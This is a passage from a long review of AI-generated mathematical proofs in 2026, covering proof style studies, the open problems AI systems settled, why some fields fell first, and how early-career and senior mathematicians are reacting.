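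Mathlib is also a demanding standard because reviewers shorten its proofs before accepting them, so Aryal looked at code that people had written for two research projects. Without automation, this code achieved 82% of the available saving, close to Mathlib and well above OpenAI. But intermediate claims made 26% of its proofs longer, about midway between the figures for Mathlib and OpenAI. Two projects are a small sample of how mathematicians write Lean.

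A proof with fewer steps isn't always easier to read. About three quarters of Mathlib's intermediate claims are used only once, but such a claim can still show the reader where the argument is heading. Repeating an argument is harder to justify, because a reader who has followed it once gains little from following it again.

### Papers on eleven open problems

AI and human proofs of open problems are harder to compare, because an AI may have produced the only known solution. In *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (September 2026), Ding compared AI texts about 11 problems with 58 human papers on the same ones. The problems included Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the forced Navier–Stokes equations and several from OpenAI's August announcement. Ding matched each AI text with up to five human papers of similar length, which produced 31 pairs.

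Ding trained six programs, each to score a different quality. One scores how much a text emphasizes solving a problem, and it learned to do this by distinguishing review articles from papers that prove theorems. The programs measure how a text presents its result and don't check the mathematics.

Positive numbers in the table mean that the AI texts scored higher. The unit is the standard deviation among human papers on the same problem, so a difference of 1 is about the typical gap between one of those papers and their average. The last column comes from a separate check, with partly different scoring programs, on the five problems for which Ding had the complete original AI texts. The main comparison used structured summaries of the AI work.

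| What the text stresses | AI minus human | 95% interval | Original AI texts, five problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | +1.01 | 0.05 to 2.08 | +0.05 |
| Linking different fields | +0.86 | 0.17 to 1.46 | +0.58 |
| Explaining the method | −1.18 | −1.85 to −0.53 | −0.53 |
| Assumptions and limits | −0.72 | −1.27 to −0.19 | −0.32 |
| Questions for later work | −1.09 | −1.90 to −0.39 | −0.11 |
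| Generality | −0.12 | −0.50 to 0.23 | −0.90 |

In the main comparison, which used summaries, the AI texts put more emphasis on solving the problem and linking fields, while the human papers put more on methods, limits and next questions. Generality shows no clear difference. Removing any one problem doesn't change the direction of any difference. But in the original texts, the difference in emphasis on solving the problem nearly disappears, and only the interval for generality excludes zero. With just five problems the intervals are wide, so this doesn't refute the main result, but it suggests that the summaries created part of it.

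The human sample is uneven, with 35 of the 58 papers on the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations and only one paper on each of five problems. Ding's formula divides by the spread among the human papers on a problem, but a single paper has no spread. Ding doesn't explain what replaced the spread for those five problems.

The two groups of authors were also in different positions. Most of the human papers came before anyone had settled the question, and mathematicians with partial results have good reason to explain their method, admit its limits and suggest what to try next. A company announcing that its model has solved a famous problem has good reason to put the solution first. The comparison therefore reflects how companies announce results more than how AI systems prove theorems. A fairer test would compare AI solutions with human papers that also settled a long-standing problem.

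### A program that could pass for a student

In 2013 Ganesalingam and Gowers tested whether readers could recognise a machine's proofs. Their program, described in *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output*, solved only routine undergraduate problems, such as showing that the intersection of two open sets is open. It had a fixed list of moves that a person might make, and it chose the first one that applied. Each kind of move had a matching sentence pattern, so the program could write up the steps of its proof in the order it had found them. A final stage removed repetition, for example by replacing a reason it had just given with "therefore".

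Ganesalingam and Gowers posted their theorem-proving program's answers to five problems on Gowers's blog, alongside answers by an undergraduate and a PhD student. They asked readers to comment on all 15 answers and rate their clarity and style, without mentioning that a computer had written some of them. Nobody suspected it, but readers generally preferred the human answers. One complaint was that the program explained at length how it had found a suitable number, whereas mathematicians normally just state the number and show that it works.

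Ganesalingam and Gowers then told readers that one answer to each problem came from a program and asked them to pick it out. At least 300 people voted on each problem, and about half were right, compared with the third expected from guessing. The program ended every proof with "we are done", which made its answers easier to identify, yet a surprising number of people were certain that a human answer was the computer's. Many of the later voters may not have been mathematicians, because a popular technology website had linked to the poll.

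These problems were easy, and the program could not have solved a research problem. But the program shows that a machine's proofs don't have to look mechanical if the machine takes only human-like steps. Language models aren't limited to such steps, and their style depends on what they learned and what people ask for.

### Does the style come from training?

Li and colleagues tried to change what GPT-6 Astra cites by changing its instructions. Telling it to prefer established theorems made almost no difference. Giving it the earlier theorems in a separate table made its citations slightly more like Heath's, but 42–48% of them were still to definitions, postulates and common notions.

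Petrov and colleagues had more success with length. When mildly asked to be brief, a typical model wrote proofs that would be judged more concise than its ordinary ones in about 83% of comparisons, according to their rating formula. A stronger request raised this to about 94%. But accuracy fell by a median of 5.5 percentage points with the mild request and 10.9 with the strong one, because models left out necessary steps. Models that wrote more than others by default mostly still did so when all of them were asked to be brief.

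People can therefore get a model to write shorter proofs by asking, but it seems harder to change what it builds its proofs from. Li and colleagues suggest that mathematicians prove general theorems partly to save themselves work later, and so get into the habit of using them. For a model, everything on the list of citable results is equally easy to use.

How a model is trained may also affect its proofs. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a review of AI reasoning in mathematics, contrasts Google's Minerva, which learned by imitating human derivations, with DeepSeek-R1, which learned by trial and reward. If the reward depends only on correctness, training does not discourage padding or proving a known theorem again instead of citing it. This would explain the habits that Li and colleagues and Aryal measured, but neither study compared models that differed only in their training.

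Proof styles already vary a good deal between models. Fable and Opus both come from Anthropic, but Opus took a different route from Euclid almost four times as often as Fable did. AI proofs have also not always been longer than human ones. Aryal notes that the first language model to write Lean proofs, in 2021, wrote shorter versions of more than a third of the Mathlib proofs it reproduced.

ProofOptimizer, a model trained to simplify formal proofs, is the most direct evidence that training can change a model's style. According to Aryal, it cuts the length of proofs of competition problems by more than half. Li and colleagues propose using training to change how models cite, either by including more human proofs in the training data or by rewarding models for using established theorems, but they have not yet tried it.

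## Which theorems machines have proved

Most of those comparisons used statements that people had already proved, but AI systems have also settled open problems. On 12 August 2026, a few days after OpenAI announced its ten results, Gowers observed that in nearly all the most famous cases, language models had found an example or counterexample rather than proved that something always holds.

### Examples before theorems

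Three of the four problems Gowers had in mind were the unit distance problem, the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, and the construction of the first non-sofic group (roughly, a group that rearrangements of finite sets can't approximate as closely as we like). The Indian Express' *When machines do math* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and credited Claude Fable 5 as his collaborator. Gowers doesn't discuss two more counterexamples from July. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, they refuted a 30-year-old conjecture about sending goods through a network and a 153-year-old conjecture of Maxwell's about the points where the forces from several electric charges cancel.

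Gowers's fourth problem concerns how many points there can be if every pair is joined by a line in one of k colours and no triangle has all its sides the same colour. Two colours are enough for five points, if the sides of a pentagon are red and its diagonals blue. Repeatedly splitting the points into halves, with a new colour for the lines between halves each time, allows 2ᵏ points. Splitting them into five groups instead, and using the pentagon pattern between groups, multiplies the number of points by 5 for every 2 colours, which gives 5^(k/2). With 20 colours, that is nearly 10 million points instead of about a million. OpenAI's model showed that the maximum eventually outgrows cᵏ for every fixed c. Gowers had once worked on the problem and had not necessarily expected to see it solved in his lifetime.

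It is hard to say what counts as a counterexample. Vinogradov's theorem states that there is a number N such that every odd number above N is the sum of three primes. Although the theorem asserts that N exists, nobody thinks of N as an example Vinogradov found, because the difficulty is in proving the claim for every odd number above N. Gowers also reserves "counterexample" for an object that refutes something people had good reason to believe. Few experts had strongly believed that all groups are sofic, so he would call the new non-sofic group an example.

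Gowers doubted that machines have a special gift for either. He thought their wide knowledge and ability to make many attempts with little effort suited some ways of looking for an example, such as trying the standard ones one by one, picking an object at random, or building one in stages so that each stage satisfies one more requirement. Other ways depend on a kind of judgement he calls "nose", such as leaving parts of the object unspecified for a while, or trying to prove that no example exists and studying where the proof fails. Gowers thought people might still have an advantage there.

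Experts' reactions partly supported him. They were often amazed at first, then decided that a suitable specialist could have found the argument with a small hint. Scientific American reports that the key step in one of the August results combined ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper. Andreas Thom of Dresden, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the step "creative and at the same time elementary".

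### The cap set test

Gowers said that a proof as surprising to him as the 2016 solution of the cap set problem would convince him that machines had got past this stage.

The card game Set is a small version of that problem. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three options, which makes 81 cards. Three cards form a "set" if each feature is the same on all three or different on all three. A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no such trio, and the largest has 20 cards. With n features there are 3ⁿ cards, and the problem is how large a cap set can be as n grows.

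Before 2016, the best proven upper limit on the size of a cap set with n features was only slightly better than 3ⁿ/n. Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt then lowered it to about 2.756ⁿ, using an idea that Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach had just introduced. With 1,000 features, the old limit allowed a cap set to contain about one card in a thousand, while the new one allows about one in 10³⁷. The proof takes only a few pages. Roughly, it treats the cards as inputs to polynomials and shows that there are too few simple polynomials to tell apart all the cards in a cap set larger than the new limit.

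Gowers remembered that the new bound was much better than the old ones, that the method was unlike anything he had thought of trying, and that a burst of work followed as people learned what the method could do. He added that a machine's proof should seem natural in hindsight and be hard to find by accident.

### What came after August

The balance between examples and theorems soon changed. According to thezvi, OpenAI's October results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and a disproof of Hadwiger's conjecture. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that good approximate answers to many optimisation problems are as hard to find as exact ones. Under Hadwiger's conjecture, which generalises the four-colour theorem, any network that needs k colours to give linked points different colours contains k separate connected groups of points, with a link between every two groups. People had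 proved it for up to six colours.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports on a further disproof, published on 26 October, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any program could solve certain logic puzzles.

The table lists some of the best-known results of 2026.

| Result | Field | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem 1196, April | Number theory | Theorem about every case |
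| Unit distance, May | Geometry | Counterexample |
| Jacobian conjecture, July | Algebra | Counterexample |
| Non-sofic group, August | Group theory | Example |
| Triangles in k colours, August | Combinatorics | Construction |
| Forced Navier–Stokes, September | Fluid equations | Construction |
| Zero-free strip for the zeta function, October | Number theory | Theorem about every case |
| Unique Games Conjecture, October | Computer science | Theorem about every case |
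| Hadwiger's conjecture, October | Graph theory | Disproof |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, October | Computer science | Disproof |
| Local smoothing, October | Analysis | Theorem about every case |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Number theory | Theorem about every case |
| Unforced Navier–Stokes, November | Fluid equations | Construction |
| Fourier transform, November | Computer science | A faster method, and a proof that no method is faster |

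Four of the five results up to August are examples or counterexamples. Of the nine since then, four are constructions or disproofs, four are theorems, and one is both. Another selection would give different numbers, but any reasonable one would include local smoothing and the Riemann hypothesis. Gowers's observation was accurate when he made it but out of date by the end of October.

Proof length is probably one reason for the change. In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026), a Nature feature from May, Thang Luong of Google DeepMind said that its models could not produce a hundred-page proof but might soon manage ten pages. Publicly available models could manage three or four. A counterexample can be very short, and Schneier notes that the one to the Jacobian conjecture was quick to check once the model had found it. By October, many of OpenAI's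 papers were more than 100 pages long, according to Hindustan Times.

It is less clear whether any of these theorems passes the cap set test. The Riemann proof comes closest. It settled the question outright, and at least one step had the right mixture of surprise and inevitability. In the letter that thezvi reprints, Alpöge expected other mathematicians to "fall out of their chairs" at Claude's proposal for the length of the chain of theta lifts, and added, "And yet, what else could it be?" But the argument derives from Stepanov's, and a person chose the setting. The method also has not yet led to a burst of new work, because mathematicians are still trying to understand it.

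The local smoothing proof also went far beyond what people had managed, but it is unclear how new its method is. Specialists needed weeks to see that OpenAI's zero-free strip combined ideas that people had already considered, and the same could happen with this proof. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* predicted that when a machine produced a proof of this kind, people would argue about whether the method had been in its training data.

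### Why some fields gave way first

AI systems first made progress in combinatorics, graph theory and number theory, especially on Erdős's problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) explains that those fields were more accessible to models than others, and that the problems vary so much in difficulty that even a weak system could solve a few. The problems were also available in one place, because in 2023 Thomas Bloom started collecting them on a website from the more than 1,000 papers in which Erdős had posed them. Where Erdős had been vague, Bloom worked out the most sensible version. In August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones. Stanford's Jared Duker Lichtman told Quanta that AI companies realised they could use the site as a benchmark.

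At first, the list also marked some solved problems as open. In January a team led by Google DeepMind ran the company's Gemini model on 700 conjectures that the site marked as open. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others. DeepMind later attempted 353 problems, but only ones already stated in formal logic, which favours subjects whose basic objects are easy to define.

Another advantage of graph theory is that its objects can be small. There are about 12 million different networks of 10 unlabeled points, and a laptop can test them all for many properties. Larger networks are too numerous to list, but a program can often check one candidate quickly, which gives a model immediate feedback on its guesses. Trefor Bazett of the University of Victoria wrote in Stuff (2026) in July that graph theory had been particularly amenable to AI while some other fields seemed quite resistant.

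These early fields also contain more conjectures. dlscience describes OpenConjecture, a collection of conjectures from recent papers. Combinatorics has the most, followed by number theory and then algebraic geometry. A machine equally good at every field would therefore solve more problems in combinatorics than in any other field.

The range of subjects had already widened by August. The ten problems in OpenAI's announcement came from combinatorics and seven other areas, including operator algebras, coding theory and lattice cryptography. The October results ranged from algebra and geometry to probability and logic. They included a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium problem in algebraic geometry. Free Press Journal lists that result among the few that needed more than OpenAI's standard procedure.

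Nobody seems to have published a count by field for either the 722 manuscripts or the Erdős problems that AI has solved, so it is hard to say how evenly they cover mathematics. Set theory appears to be one gap. The set theorist Asaf Karagila wrote in November that it had come through the October release "relatively unscathed" (Karagila 2026, *Blog posts from 2026*). This could mean that set theory is hard for machines or that OpenAI tried few of its problems.

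### A method that people had missed

Erdős problem 1196 was an early exception to Gowers's pattern, and it illustrates how human habits can keep mathematicians from finding a proof. A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of them divides another, as with 2, 5, 9 and 21. Erdős measured such a set by adding up 1/(a × ln a) for every number a in it. The sum for the primes is about 1.64, and Lichtman had already proved that no primitive set has a larger sum.

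A set of whole numbers greater than 1 is primitive if no number in it divides another. In the 1960s Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that if every number in a primitive set is large, the sum of 1/(n log n) over the numbers n in the set can exceed 1 only slightly. Lichtman later proved an upper bound of about 1.399. In April 2026 Liam Price, an amateur, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro, which proved the conjecture autonomously.

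Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, explain the idea using random chains. Each step divides the current number by a randomly chosen prime, or power of a prime, that goes into it, until only 1 is left. From 12, the first step divides by 3 with probability ln 3/ln 12 (about 44%), by 2 with probability ln 2/ln 12 (about 28%), and by 4 with the same probability as 2. These probabilities add up to 100% because 3 × 2 × 2 = 12.

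Each number in the chain divides the one before it, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them. The chances that the chain passes through each member of the set therefore add up to at most 1. With suitable starting points, the chance of passing through a large number a is almost exactly 1/(a × ln a). So Erdős's total is at most about 1, as he and his colleagues had conjectured.

Earlier work since Erdős's 1935 paper had in effect used a chain with no randomness, which always removes the largest prime factor. Alexeev and colleagues, who include Lichtman and Terence Tao, write that specialists seem to have overlooked the random version. This is what Lichtman meant when he compared the proof to a chess opening that human taste had ruled out. Castelvecchi cites online commenters who said that people who had attempted the problem began by translating it into probability. According to Tao,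 GPT kept the problem in terms of whole numbers, but its proof implicitly linked them to probability.

The method soon gave a proof of another 1966 conjecture, about long chains of numbers in which each divides the next, and a shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem. It also settled a corrected version of the Banks–Martin conjecture, which specialists had regarded as a master theorem for the subject. Other people extended the idea to polynomials and permutations. This resembles what happened after the cap set proof, but in a much smaller area of mathematics. Daniel Litt called the original result "reasonably interesting", higher praise than he had given earlier AI solutions to Erdős's problems.

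### Definitions, theories and new questions

Machines have a much thinner record in the parts of mathematics that come before and after a proof. In July Epoch AI wrote that even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques, and that developing a new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step. In August Schneier similarly described current systems as strong at recombining ideas and weak at building deep, sustained theory.

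On problem 1196, GPT supplied the proof, and the human authors turned it into a general method with names and definitions. Tao conjectured that a certain ideal system of weights existed for the random chains, George Lowther proved that it did, and Will Sawin and Kevin Barreto independently found a formula for it. A further concept, a random process built from the zeta function, was implicit in several proofs that another group had generated with GPT-5.4, but a person had to notice and describe it.

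Something similar may be true of the Riemann proof. Its code must define many objects, and some may deserve to become standard, but mathematicians would have to find them first. So machine-made theories are lacking partly because too few people read the code.

There is some evidence that machines can ask reasonable questions. Alexeev and colleagues say that five remarks in their paper grew out of GPT's suggestions, though they discarded several others. One remark extends the main theorem to sets that are not quite primitive. If a set contains no chain of more than h numbers in which each divides the next, the limit rises from about 1 to about h. This generalisation is sensible, but a good referee might have suggested it.

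A better example comes from Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. Bazett describes a project in which AI examined the results of an exhaustive computer search, conjectured a general pattern and then proved it. Like the conjecture about knots, this one would fail the Birch Test because its discoverers also proved it.

People have adopted mathematical methods from machines more readily than questions. Adding pairs of numbers from 1 to 10 gives only 19 different sums, but multiplying pairs gives 42 different products. The powers of 2 from 1 to 512 give 55 sums but only 19 products. The sum-product conjecture is, roughly, that no large set has both few sums and few products. Soon after OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Bloom and three other mathematicians used related techniques to find sets of real numbers that violate the sum-product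 conjecture. The version for whole numbers was still open in August.

Many who point out this gap expect it to close. Schneier guessed that machines would develop new theories "sooner rather than later". Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* said in the spring that people could still ask more interesting questions than AI, but that this might not last. Mark Sellke of OpenAI told Castelvecchi that humans would choose the problems "for a while". The economist Joshua Gans, whom thezvi quotes, wrote in October that nobody could yet show that AI was better at making conjectures, but that it would probably not take long to show this.

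These forecasters can point out that machines closed the gap between finding counterexamples and proving theorems within three months. But progress on definitions could be slower, even if nothing prevents it, because a proof checker can score a theorem and no program can fully judge the worth of a definition.

### Did the companies choose the pattern?

The pattern may reflect which problems companies tried rather than what machines are good at. The blog post *Slopocalypse* argues that OpenAI went after the problems that earn mathematicians credit, which are only a proxy for new understanding. Epoch AI's list leans towards combinatorics and questions that ask for a specific object, because a program has to be able to check the answer. Epoch AI acknowledges this bias and says that AI may be especially well suited to such problems, in which case the list would make AI look better at mathematics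 in general than it is.

This explanation probably accounts for much of the distribution by field. The early results came from Erdős's problems largely because Bloom had made a list of them. It explains the Riemann hypothesis less well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, argued that people could previously ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that the Riemann hypothesis had been named in advance for decades. Companies also tried harder problems than the ones they solved. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Astra model failed on the Millennium problems in the summer, before the company put thousands of agents on them.

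The early run of counterexamples may owe more to mathematicians' choices than to companies'. Most people who worked on the unit distance problem were trying to prove Erdős right. Suppose that 90 of 100 conjectures are true, and that people eventually prove 80% of the true ones but refute only 20% of the false ones. That leaves 18 true and 8 false conjectures open, so the false share rises from 10% to 31%. A machine that tries both directions on old problems will then find many counterexamples, even if it is no better at refuting conjectures than at proving them. False conjectures can last a long time. One that Euler made in 1782 stood for nearly 180 years before three mathematicians refuted it.

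OpenAI could test most of this by publishing the roughly 3,600 problems its model failed to solve in October, sorted by field and by the answer experts had expected. Even that would not show whether machines can build theories, because the company's standard prompt asked for the solution to a stated problem. A model that replied with a new definition or a better question would have counted as a failure.

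## How mathematicians are changing what they pursue and value

AI's success on open problems has led many mathematicians to reconsider which questions are worth their time. Graduate students and postdocs have the most to lose because they don't yet have permanent posts. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 of them in the autumn of 2026 for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*.

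### What early-career mathematicians report

Brandenberger and colleagues at MIT first surveyed their own department's graduate students. They then ran a larger online survey from 17 September to 8 October, asking people at other universities to forward it to departmental mailing lists. Others heard about it by word of mouth or in conference group chats. Replies came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, with some in Canada, India and Europe. About 85% of respondents were graduate students, and most worked in pure mathematics.

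Of the 266 people who answered the question, 69.9% said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. This figure doesn't show how many plan to leave, because someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone whose chance fell from 90% to 10%.

The sample wasn't random either, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. If people whose chances had fallen were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be about 54%. If they were three times as likely, it would be 44%. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an "informal temperature check" and warn that their own opinions may have affected the questions and the choice of whom to contact. The timing may instead have made the share too low, since nearly all the replies came before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts on 6 October,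 and all of them came before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Respondents described using AI to search the literature, work through difficult papers, prove technical lemmas, write code and find mistakes in drafts. A few had tried it and found it useless. One person who regularly gets suggestions from AI now gets stuck less often, but has missed obvious observations that the AI didn't suggest, because "if you're given 5 ideas, it's hard to keep looking for a 6th". Of the 181 people who said how they paid for a subscription, 62% paid at least part of it themselves. Unequal access to computing was one of the worries that enthusiasts and sceptics shared most.

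Established mathematicians use AI for much the same things. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, lists proving and formalizing theorems, preparing teaching notes and proofreading exams, and calls AI a fantastic tool "at this stage in my career". Students are at an earlier stage, and one respondent pointed out that senior researchers proved their ability before AI existed, and asked how a hiring committee would recognise talent in someone whose papers a machine could reproduce. Another would prefer never to use AI but feels forced to because competitors use it.

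### Avoiding problems that a machine might solve

Some people have already given up problems because they expect a machine to solve them. One respondent said that working on published conjectures felt risky, since AI might settle one in a single attempt after they had spent two months on it, and that this had put them off at least two projects. Another, who doesn't use AI, is unsure what to work on besides problems they invent themselves and nobody has written down. A third used to enjoy finding technical proofs, but switched to more conceptual work after AI immediately found a short proof of a lemma they had spent two weeks on.

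These are individual accounts, and nobody knows how common such decisions are. Brandenberger and colleagues did not ask everyone whether they had dropped a problem, and they published only about half of the written answers, chosen at random. Some respondents had so far only worried about it. One was anxious about starting anything that would take years, but said that AI hadn't yet overtaken long projects in their field. After Thurston's early theorems, mathematicians abandoned a whole subject within a few years, whereas the reports about AI describe people leaving projects. Most of these reports concern a fear of being beaten to the answer rather than of never understanding the subject.

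People have also become more secretive. One respondent thinks it is no longer safe to mention open problems or future directions in a paper. Another used to love discussing unfinished work but now avoids it. In one laboratory, a visiting graduate student heard a talk about work in progress and then privately sent the group's leader an AI proof of one of the problems. Secrecy harms mathematics because mathematicians find good problems largely by reading and listening to one another. Bloom could build his list of Erdős problems only because Erdős published so many questions he couldn't answer.

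Small problems also help students learn, even when the results have little value. One respondent's first paper came from an older student who needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations. AI could do them now, but the respondent learned a lot from the work, gained a mentor, and wants supervisors to keep giving students such projects. This would work if examiners and journals accepted the results, but another respondent says partial results are already unpublishable because someone may quickly solve the whole problem.

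Mathematicians might also be drawn to problems because machines can help with them. According to a UC San Diego article on the Leiden Declaration, growing corporate involvement could lead researchers to favour questions that suit automation over more important ones. This is only a warning so far, but it could happen alongside the retreat some students describe, with companies and AI users crowding into the problems that others leave.

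### Is understanding the aim?

For a long time mathematicians didn't have to agree on what they were trying to achieve. Understanding AI reports that at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, Tao listed several reasons for doing research and said that until recently these goals had been "aligned". Anyone who solved a hard problem usually came to understand something new, and gave other people working on it a reason to talk to one another. If a machine solves the problem, mathematicians can have the solution without the understanding or the conversations. Tao thought they were very close to having a major result that a computer had verified and no human could explain. Four months later, a computer had verified the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and no human could explain it.

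Thurston argued in 1994 that the real aim of mathematics was understanding. As Collas (2026) notes in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Thurston began by asking how mathematicians advance human understanding, rather than how they prove theorems, and answered that they are "finding ways for people to understand and think about mathematics". One of his examples is the derivative. We can think of it as the slope of a curve, as a speed, as the best straight-line approximation near a point, or as a rule for rearranging formulas. These all fit the same formal definition, so we couldn't tell from a list of proved theorems which one a person had in mind. But someone who can switch between them can solve problems that someone who knows only one can't.

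His experience with foliations had also taught him that people want "personal understanding" more than they want answers. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much of his time giving others the background they needed, although he could have proved more theorems alone. So individual mathematicians have changed what they pursue for this reason before.

Twenty-five Fields Medallists made a related argument on 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they say that the solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians spent years discussing and simplifying until a student could learn them from a textbook. Solving the problem was "only a tool and proxy" for this understanding. The medallists fear that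 companies producing solutions ever faster as a benchmark will damage the process that made solutions valuable. They also value problems for training students, who learn to ask new questions by working on old ones. Thousands of mathematicians signed within five days, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson discuss a thought experiment by the philosopher Yehuda Rav, who in 1999 imagined an oracle that could determine whether any mathematical statement was true. Rav thought the oracle would be a disaster for mathematics, because people invent methods and concepts while looking for proofs, and would stop inventing them if they no longer had to look.

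Unlike Rav's oracle, today's AI systems supply proofs that people can learn from. Mathematicians soon applied the idea behind the unit distance counterexample to the sum-product conjecture. That weakens the argument that machine proofs contribute nothing by themselves, but it doesn't answer Rav's worry about what people lose when they stop searching. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* applies this worry to the supply of conjectures. Mathematicians have always come up with new conjectures while struggling with old ones, so if machines settle conjectures without producing more, the good ones may run out.

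Gowers agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but would not sign the declaration, for reasons he gives in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026). Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that end, others mainly want to understand and use problems as a means, and most are somewhere in between. Gowers thinks this variety has been good for the subject, and he didn't want to tell a large part of the profession, including himself, that its temperament was wrong.

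He does agree that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences of 7, 19, 37 and 61, whose differences are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are both 6. He found that repeated differences of fourth powers reach a constant 24, and those of nth powers reach 1 × 2 × 3 × … × n. This got him no closer to Fermat's theorem, but when teachers later covered such sequences, he understood them much better than he otherwise would have.

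M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, agrees in a reply published in Proofs and Prompts that understanding matters more than results. But he points out that universities and journals have rewarded results for decades, so it seems odd to blame machines for producing them efficiently. He wishes the medallists had demanded changes to that system. His complaint is fair, because the declaration says little about how mathematicians should change their own institutions.

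Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disputes the argument itself in the other reply. Mathematicians already use theorems whose proofs they haven't studied, so each understands only some of the mathematics they rely on. Finding a ship's longitude was once a major scientific problem, and nobody now regrets that satellites do it for us. But most people want to know their longitude to get somewhere. In much of pure mathematics, nobody plans to use the result, and people gain mostly understanding. Nguyen's argument is stronger for mathematics that engineers and scientists apply.

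### Could machines explain better than people?

If understanding is the aim, machines might eventually serve it better than people do, but so far their explanations have been uneven. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, who helped write the human version of the unit distance proof, says in The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026) that the top models explain the easy parts of an argument at length and hurry through the hard ones. First Proof's referees had the same complaint. One survey respondent has been stuck for weeks because their project depends on an AI-written paper whose main theorem they can't understand, and none of the paper's human authors could clarify it.

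But others already learn from AI. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis, told Understanding AI that learning a tool from an unfamiliar field once meant reading a 500-page textbook that might prove irrelevant. AI now directs him to the parts he needs. One survey respondent finds AI at least as helpful as their advisor. Tsimerman expects the remaining gaps to close, as earlier ones did. It would be unwise to build a profession on the assumption that machines will always explain badly.

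People may need to struggle with a subject to understand it, so even a perfect explanation might not be enough. A respondent who often asks AI to break down an argument step by step finds it harder each time to read a paper without help. Another compares a machine's proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. The respondent can walk across and see that every plank is solid, but has never touched the valley walls and doesn't know why the bridge had to be there. Mathematicians have always read other people's proofs, and this respondent admits that nobody can rediscover everything, but worries that there may be nobody to ask who has climbed through the valley.

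### What might be left for people

Deng and Ellenberg expect mathematicians to keep moving on to work that machines can't yet do, like "action heroes outracing a fireball", as Ellenberg puts it. Some respondents already work this way. One spends less time on details and more on how the pieces of a project fit together, and can pursue several projects at once. But this respondent has become more pessimistic as they have become more productive, and thinks AI may overtake them at those tasks too within a year. Calculators only did the calculations they were given, so people could move on to higher-level work, but a system that can also choose the next step may leave no higher-level work for people to do.

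Deng also signed the medallists' declaration, so optimism about the work doesn't rule out alarm about how companies are using the technology.

Litt's essay *Mathematics in the Library of Babel* describes a future in which machines do all the proving. The title comes from a Borges story about a library containing every possible book. Litt imagines a library with a proof of every theorem and excellent guides who can find and explain any of them. He thinks a mathematician there would be "unbelievably excited", and would ask how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the Hodge conjecture and whatever had always puzzled them, and keep working until they understood the answers. This is a good argument that people would still want to do mathematics, though it doesn't show that anyone would pay them to.

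At a meeting of about 40 mathematicians at OpenAI in August, Litt gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics", describing a future in which AI produces so much advanced research that there is little reason to employ experts and human expertise disappears. He thinks this is unlikely if mathematicians adapt. In a later essay with the same title, summarised in Monitor.hr's *Samo da se ne preračuna*, he argues that what matters is whether people understand a proof, not where it came from, and that we should be delighted if a machine can solve a problem for the price of a good dinner. The critic Zvonimir Šikić objects that Litt assumes the profession can adapt but doesn't show how.

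Many people hope that mathematicians will become interpreters of machine results, work that Tao and others call proof digestion. It includes everything between a proof passing a checker and mathematicians understanding it well, such as simplifying the argument, giving talks and writing textbooks. Some of this is already happening. Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom quickly published a simpler version of OpenAI's non-sofic group, and by early December, Defector reports, at least some Fields Medallists were beginning to understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But these results are famous, and nobody has shown that enough people are willing to read hundreds of less exciting ones. Gowers fears a vast literature that no community understands, like papers from many decades ago that nobody reads any more.

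Several survey respondents dislike the prospect. One thinks tenured professors are leading the discussion as they decide what to do once machines beat them at proving theorems, and doubts that anyone will fund digestion on a large scale. Another thinks the social side of mathematics may improve once solving problems matters less. Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study, a panelist in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), already sees research more as storytelling than as proving, with proofs as part of the story's grammar. Mathematicians who share his view would lose less than those who love solving problems.

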